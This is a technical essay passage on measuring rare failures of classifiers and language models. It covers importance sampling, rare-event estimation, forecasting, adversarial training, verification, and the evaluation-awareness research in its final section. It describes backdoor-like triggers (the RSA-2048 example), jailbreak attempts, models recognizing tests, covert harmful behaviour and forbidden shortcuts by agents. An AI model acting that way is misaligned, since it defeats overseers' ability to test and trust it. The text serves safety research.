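The trials must also be the kind of case that the failure rate describes. To bound the share of harmful messages that a filter misses, a developer needs 300,000 harmful messages. If one message in 100 is harmful, finding them requires searching through 30 million. Testing 300 rewordings of each of 1,000 messages provides far less evidence than 300,000 independent trials, because a filter that misses one message tends to miss similar ones.

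### How labeling errors swamp the estimate

At these rates, even careful labelers make more mistakes than the classifier. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of correct results as failures. In 300,000 trials they will record about 3 real failures and 300 false ones, so the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Rechecking the 303 apparent failures will remove most of the false ones.

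Failures that the labelers overlook are harder to correct for. If they miss one in five, the upper bound after a clean test rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$, and the developer needs 375,000 trials instead of 300,000. That correction assumes the developer knows the miss rate, which could be much higher for the cases that fool the classifier, since a subtle hint of injury can get past a tired reader too. Finding the overlooked failures would mean checking almost all the results again.

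Automated judges are cheaper but don't remove the problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the judge and acknowledge that its mistakes could distort their estimates. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways the judge would not detect.

### Sampling where failures are likelier

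Importance sampling takes more test inputs from places where failures are likely, then gives each of those inputs less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier fails on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every input that could fail in use. (The injury project used weights for a related purpose, to account for its generator's retries.)

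For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and the classifier fails on one in 1,000 of these and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A developer who draws half of 10,000 test inputs from the hard ones can expect five failures, each with a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. The estimate is then $5\times0.02/10{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, finding five failures would take about 500,000 trials.

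The method is less reliable if the developer is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the easy inputs also fail once in 100,000, which makes the true rate about 2 in 100,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 easy trials fails, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If one of them fails, its weight of 1.98 makes the estimate about ten times too high.

Uesato and colleagues searched for rare failures using data from weaker versions of the same system. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. One of the standing agents fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to train a failure predictor on its falls alone. Earlier versions had fallen far more often during training, so the researchers used those records to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew starting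 conditions at random and kept each one with a probability that rose with the predicted risk.

This method needed 750 driving trials instead of 11,000, and 15,000 standing trials instead of 510,000, to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. It depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside it, which at most doubles the number of trials. They also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. On the standing task, this typically found a failure about ten times as fast as random testing, but one agent passed all its old cases and still fell in new ones.

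Without weaker versions to learn from, a developer can look for patterns in the current version's failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave language models math problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. On one template, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method tests a batch of problems, shifts the sampling toward values that appeared in failures, and repeats. For one combination of model and template, it needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling for equally precise results. The reduction was no more than about 17-fold for any other combination, and there was almost no reduction where failures were spread out. The early batches must also contain some failures, because the method uses them to adjust the sampling.

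### When the output is random

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

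Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer samples by using an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from this version and weight each by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

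To estimate the probability of much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They guide the training with a smooth score related to the event, so they don't need examples of it. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, a small model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within, on average, a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

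*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), uses the original model to generate many answers in parallel, without building a second model. At intervals, the method copies partial answers that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed half as many samples as ordinary sampling, but a version that was poor at identifying which partial answers were likely to fail needed more than twice as many as ordinary sampling.

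The weighted ensemble's main advantage is that its samples can be reused when the definition of a failure changes. When the researchers lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, estimates that reused samples from two specialized samplers were about 60% too low, because those samplers had concentrated on the old definition. Estimates from most versions of the weighted ensemble were off by no more than about 2%. A developer who expects to revise the labeling rules has reason to prefer the ensemble, even though its efficiency gains are smaller.

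### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling has to find some failures before it can estimate their rate, and some are nearly impossible to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the chance of getting that code is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

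Wu and Hilton looked for a similar shortcut in small language models with one to four layers. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

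One method records the model's final activations and splits each into a component in a direction that favors the rare token and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and calculates the share that would produce the token. This estimate is valid if the components and remainders are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

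In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the activation method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than both. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

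Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. At each stage, they keep the activations closest to producing the token, make varied copies of them, and raise the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of five stages, the estimate is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. The staged method was less biased than the older activation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. The older method scored better under a rule that heavily penalized underestimates, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer overestimates.

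Both papers tested only single tokens, small models and artificial inputs whose tokens are chosen independently, so their results can't support a safety claim about a classifier that reads ordinary text. Wu and Hilton are interested in the approach partly because developers could train a model to lower the estimate. Training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but training against an estimate from activations could reduce failures that no search has found.

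### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), uses a small sample of queries to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment. For each query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the harmful behavior. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

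$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $\beta$ from the ten highest probabilities in the sample, then extend the curve.

Suppose that $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, $Q(100{,}000)$ is about 1.7%. Researchers can therefore predict a substantial risk at scale from a sample in which no query had more than a tiny chance of causing harm.

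In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer, because sampling many answers to every query took too much computation. The estimates of Angell and colleagues could replace this proxy.

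The forecasts depend heavily on ten queries, and Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The forecasts also rely on the deployed model receiving the same kinds of queries as those in the sample, from people who don't adapt to its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input has no probability to extrapolate, so a developer would have to use another continuous measure, such as the classifier's score.

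### A different mix, a different rate

These estimates apply only to the distribution that the developer sampled or weighted toward. In the earlier example where only hard inputs fail, the failure rate was 1 in 100,000 because 1% of inputs were hard. With the same classifier, the rate rises to 1 in 5,000 if 20% of inputs are hard, and an attacker who sends only hard inputs succeeds once in 1,000 tries.

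Ordinary rewording can have a much larger effect. Angell and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase harmful requests without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 versions raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Measuring each group separately shows how the mix affects the result, but the estimates for small groups are noisy. Suppose a test set has 56 examples from the worst group, as many as the Waterbirds training set has of waterbirds on land. If the classifier gets 50 right, its measured accuracy is 89%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%. Each additional mistake lowers the measured accuracy by 1.8 points. Even if the classifier gets all 56 right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. Halving the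 width of an interval takes roughly four times as many examples.

Like a cluster of errors, the worst of several groups can look bad by chance. With ten groups of 56 examples and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the worst measured accuracy will typically be about 84%. A difference of a few points in worst-group accuracy between two training methods may therefore be due to chance.

### Measures that suit an attacker

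An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so their frequency in ordinary use is a weak predictor of how soon the attacker will find one. The average time or money spent per successful attack is a more useful measure, but it depends on the attacker's tools as well as the system. In the driving tests of Uesato and colleagues, finding a crash typically took 2.7 hours with random testing and 1.1 minutes with the failure predictor, or about 6 minutes including the time to train it. A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore requires equally skilled attackers with the same tools.

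The rule of three also applies to time. If successes come at a constant rate, $H$ hours of attacks without one imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least $H/3$ hours per success. Under that assumption, the 1,700 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's 2026 system without finding a universal jailbreak would imply an average of at least about 570 hours per jailbreak. But attackers learn as they go, so the rate may rise. In Anthropic's public test the year before, all the full successes came in the last two days.

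Evaluators should report how many attempts the attacker gets alongside the success rate. An attack with a 0.1% chance of working on each independent try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries. Evaluators should also let the attacker study the finished classifier's responses and revise the attack.

Developers can leave an entire type of attack out of training, such as translation into another language, and measure how often it succeeds. A random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one way of searching for failures generally transfers poorly to others, so familiar attacks can succeed far less often than new ones. Holding out each type in turn and reporting the worst result gives a better idea of how the classifier will handle a new type. Once developers train on a held-out type, they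 need a different one for the next test.

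## What follows when the search finds no more failures

When an adversary stops finding failures, there may be none left, or the adversary may be unable to find the rest. The empty search looks the same either way. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, considers the most favorable case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where test inputs come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose a model passes $n$ tests without a failure and then handles $m$ real inputs. If all failure rates were equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one failure in use is

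$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If all failure rates were considered equally likely before testing, then after a million clean tests the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 inputs, 50% in the next million and 99.9% in the next billion. A developer who can't accept even one failure therefore needs far more tests than uses, or a different kind of argument.

### Hardening a learner before each episode

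Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, first published in 2016, models this problem. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. A learner goes through a series of episodes. Each episode earns a reward between 0 and 1 and produces a transcript of what the learner observed and did. For a classifier, an episode is a single input and its label.

During training, the developer can show any transcript to an oracle that recognizes catastrophes, such as a human reviewer. The transcript can be invented, so training can begin before the first real episode. Once the learner is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them.

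Given unlimited access to the oracle, a developer can harden any learner by repeating two steps before each episode:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of $-1$ and return to step 1.

If the learner is competent, the loop ends after adding at most as many transcripts as the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus one per episode. The search is difficult because an episode with 100 observations, each taking one of ten values, has $10^{100}$ possible sequences.

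Christiano therefore replaces the full search with a second model that plays the part of the environment and earns a reward for each catastrophe it causes. A real episode begins only after this adversary has failed $N$ times in a row. He hoped an adversary could become good enough that if it couldn't cause a catastrophe, the real environment couldn't either. But he saw serious problems with the idea, which he discusses further in a post called *Red teams*, and did not expect it to work on its own. Redwood's injury project had a similar design, with contractors as the adversary and labelers as the oracle.

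The oracle's judgments also have to be correct. A powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

He also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A filter can meet this condition by rejecting everything, but it then earns little reward. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a strong assumption for systems that act in the world. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe regardless of the learner's actions. The developer must then limit the environments or have the oracle judge decisions rather than outcomes, as it does in Christiano's definition. Shah suspected that this changes the goal from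 preventing every catastrophe to training a system that never knowingly causes one.

### Two bandit models

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and sees the result only for the arm it picked. *Online Learning 2*, a post on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, uses this setting to calculate how much testing a learner needs. (Taylor's idea about equilibria of retraining appeared earlier.) Each arm is a policy the learner could adopt. On input $x$, arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and has a probability $C(x,i)$ of causing a catastrophe. The payoff is

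$$M(x,i)=R(x,i)-\frac{C(x,i)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. If $\tau$ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward. The learner first explores, in a simulation or under human review, where catastrophes do no harm. It then chooses one arm for good. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that arm's average payoff should be within $\epsilon$ of the best.

A standard bandit algorithm needs a number of steps on the order of

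$$\frac{K\,(b+1/\tau)^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The $1/\tau$ makes this number enormous, because the learner has to wait for rare catastrophes to turn up by chance. Suppose instead that a red team guesses where each arm's catastrophes lie. Let $q_i$ be the distribution of inputs on which arm $i$ causes catastrophes, and $\hat q_i$ the guess. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every input at least $1/a$ of its true probability, for some known constant $a$. The learner draws $x$ from the deployment distribution $p$ and $x'$ from the guess, and uses the payoff

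$$S_i=R(x,i)-\min\left\{a(b+\epsilon),\ \frac{p(x')\,C(x',i)}{\tau\,\hat q_i(x')}\right\}$$

The fraction is the risk penalty, reweighted as in importance sampling, and the minimum caps it. The term $a(b+\epsilon)$ replaces $1/\tau$ in the bound. With $b=1$, $\tau=10^{-6}$, $a=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 80 million.

Even with the cap, a dangerous arm never has the highest payoff. The grain of truth ensures that no single penalty exceeds $a$ times the arm's average penalty, so an arm whose average is at most $b+\epsilon$ never reaches the cap. An arm with a higher average has an average capped penalty of at least $b+\epsilon$, so its payoff is at most $-\epsilon$. The model assumes that one arm carries no risk, and that arm's payoff is at least 0.

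The learner has to know $p$, because it needs $p(x')$ to weight each test. It also needs a red team whose guess gives nonzero probability to every input that causes a catastrophe, since otherwise no value of $a$ is large enough. The bound expresses coverage as a number but doesn't provide a way to find it. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to produce for every arm and input, and that the method fails if the system can escape its simulation, because catastrophes during exploration are then real.

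A follow-up to the post removes the fixed input distribution and the separate exploration phase. At each step, the learner states its probability of picking each arm, and an adversary then sets every arm's reward and risk. After drawing an arm, the learner either checks it, which reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing, or uses it, which earns the payoff without revealing it. Over $T$ steps, the number of checks and the payoff lost compared with the best single arm both grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, whatever the value of $\tau$. Ignoring constants, the learner would check 10% of steps when $T$ is a million and 1% when $T$ is a trillion.

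This learner has an estimate at each step of how often it should check, instead of a red team's guess. The estimates can be too high, within a constant factor overall, but never too low, and the learner must always check any choice whose risk is above a set limit. These conditions assume a warning before every serious failure, which is much of what failure mining is supposed to provide. The model also requires an arm that is always safe. A self-driving car in traffic, unlike many systems, can't stay safe by doing nothing.

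Later papers describe other ways for the learner to avoid a fatal mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) let the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The learner tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This goal is demanding because a 99.9% chance per round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act.

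### Failures that testing can't reach

In 2018, Christiano illustrated the main objection to relying on a search. Suppose the $N$th failure turns up after $2^N$ seconds of searching. A year of testing then finds 24 failures, and a second year finds one more. But a million copies of the system in use for a year amount to a million years of searching, enough to run into 44 failures, 20 of which the developer did not find in the first year of testing.

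The doubling is only an illustration. With these numbers, 20 new failures in a million years of combined use would be an excellent record for a comment filter. It would offer little reassurance if attackers could share and repeat each failure, as they do with jailbreaks, or if a single failure did irreversible harm.

Shah thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but saw no good way to know that it had. Christiano had already written that undetected failures were likely to remain, so they hardly differed on this point. His replies to the objection discuss how to make the adversary's job easier or narrow the kind of failure it must find.

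### Using the model's internals

An adversary that can inspect the model could use interpretability tools, which help people understand what a network computes, to find likely failures. These tools could also allow a broader definition of success, in which the adversary wins if the model's internal processing looks as though it would lead to a catastrophe in some other situation.

Christiano also suggests letting the adversary change part of the model's internal computation. Latent adversarial training does this by altering a network's activations during training. In experiments on images and text, it could make models more robust to kinds of failure that had no examples in the training data. The altered activations may represent situations that nobody thought to test, but they may also represent situations that can't occur, because real inputs can't produce every pattern of activations.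 An adversary with no limits could make any classifier give any answer by overwriting its last layer, so the developer has to choose how far the adversary can change the activations, much like choosing the radius of an uncertainty set.

Shah expected transparency tools to add some safety but not guarantee it, because nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Christiano warned that if developers keep retraining a model to remove the failures their tools can show, the remaining failures may be the ones the tools can't show. He advised anyone who isn't confident in their methods to treat finding a failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project instead of training the failure away.

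### Malign and benign failures

Christiano is hopeful mostly because he aims to eliminate only malign failures, in which the model stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended, using its abilities against the people it should serve. He thinks this may be possible. He considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, in which the model meets a situation it can't handle and behaves erratically or in a way that serves an attacker.

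He argues that training makes a model competent only at what helps it on the training data. A part of the network that never does anything on those data has had no pressure to become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that also run during training, where developers can look for them. Developers could then study how the model processes inputs they already have, instead of imagining every input it might receive.

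Shah took this to assume that models don't generalize well beyond their training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano replied that he was assuming only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, because training made them intelligent. Those parts can also work well outside training. Shah found the argument clearer after this reply. Developers still have to recognize a harmful goal in a network that behaves faultlessly during training.

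For ordinary classifiers, the narrower target excludes most of the failures that matter. An overlooked tumor and a disguised request that gets past a guard classifier both count as benign failures here. The distinction between benign and other failures is also not always clear. If a system predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that scores best under its predictions, a small prediction error can direct a very capable search toward the wrong result.

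### Proving that no failure exists

Verification replaces the search with a certificate that no failing input exists. Christiano describes search and verification as duals in the optimization sense. Each input the adversary finds gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The simplest certificate lists every input and shows that the model handles each one correctly, but there are too many inputs to list, just as there are too many to search exhaustively.

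A certificate becomes shorter if it covers a larger but simpler set of attacks, but this can make a safe model impossible to certify. Suppose that a network has one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and two hidden units, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=-x$, and that it fails if its score $h_1+h_2+2.5$ is below 0. Instead of checking every $x$, we can let the adversary set each hidden unit separately to any value between $-1$ and 1. The lowest possible score is then 0.5, so no input can cause a failure. But if the constant is 0.5 instead of 2.5, the same method gives a lowest score of $-1.5$ and proves nothing, although the true score is always 0.5. This happens because the adversary can choose $h_1=h_2=-1$, which no real input produces.

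A certificate also needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as failure. For small changes to a picture, failure can be defined as a change in the label. Nobody has defined exactly which sentences imply an injury. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) discusses a verification program with three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a procedure that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still counts a mathematically well-defined measure of good behavior among the things its research needs.

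Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, or starting from a simple trusted core and building up in steps. He found none of his suggestions satisfactory alone. Shah thought that passing guarantees from one model to another might work in theory but would take too much computation, because most verification methods assume quick and unlimited access to the specification. Christiano answered that a somewhat slower specification would only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. Shah worried more that a worst-case guarantee takes far more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse in complex environments. Christiano thought the ratio might stay manageable if the property is easy to satisfy and the task uses most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the computation required was not a clear obstacle, though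 neither had measurements to settle the question.

### Describing inputs that nobody can construct

Some failures cannot be found by any search over concrete inputs. Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. Tests would find no failures until someone published the factors, and the model would then fail on inputs containing them.

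In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. A judge then has to work out how the model would behave on inputs that fit it. Christiano requires that the model can fairly easily behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find one on which it doesn't, if one exists. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", on which no model could behave acceptably.

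Hubinger replaces this ban with probabilities. For a description $\alpha$, the judge estimates

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behavior}\mid\alpha)$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the chance that an input in use fits the description. An impossible or far-fetched description gets a low score without any special rule. If the judge thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will ever meet the factors, and is sure that it would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.02.

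The judge can't sample from inputs that nobody can build, so it has to estimate the conditional probability from the model's internals. This requires transparency tools that a deceptive model can't fool. Hubinger's judge is also an amplified version of the model itself, with people helping at least at the start, and it has to stay trustworthy even if the model is not. He suggests that an older, trusted version could be the judge. Relaxed adversarial training removes the need to construct the input, but it relies mostly on methods that don't yet exist in reliable form.

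### When a model recognizes the test

A model can recognize many tests without cryptography, because they look contrived. The evidence for this is mostly about language models and agents. Unlike a small comment filter, which has no plans, a large language model acting as a guard or judge might have some that it could advance by recognizing a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores suggest an upper limit on how often the models would notice a test unprompted, provided they answered honestly.

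A model may also notice that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models, linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's activations. The developers of the Beam model compare how often it mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model may be aware of a test even when it doesn't mention it.

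A model can recognize a test without acting differently, and if its behavior does change, the change can be in either direction. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior. In a quick, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's share fell only from 57% to 53%.

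Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The size of the effect also often goes unreported. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic judged that awareness of testing had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior.

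More realistic tests can help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, simulates a new model's deployment using recent real conversations with identifying details removed. A model that can't tell tests from real use could still misbehave at random, with some chance of doing so only after release. In Hubinger's mathematical model, even at the rate most likely to get it through a million tests and then produce misbehavior within 10,000 uses, it would pass the tests only about 37% of the time. If it passed, it would have about a 1% chance of misbehaving in those uses. But replayed conversations can contain only what users have already sent, so a model that misbehaves only when shown the factors of RSA-2048 would pass every test.
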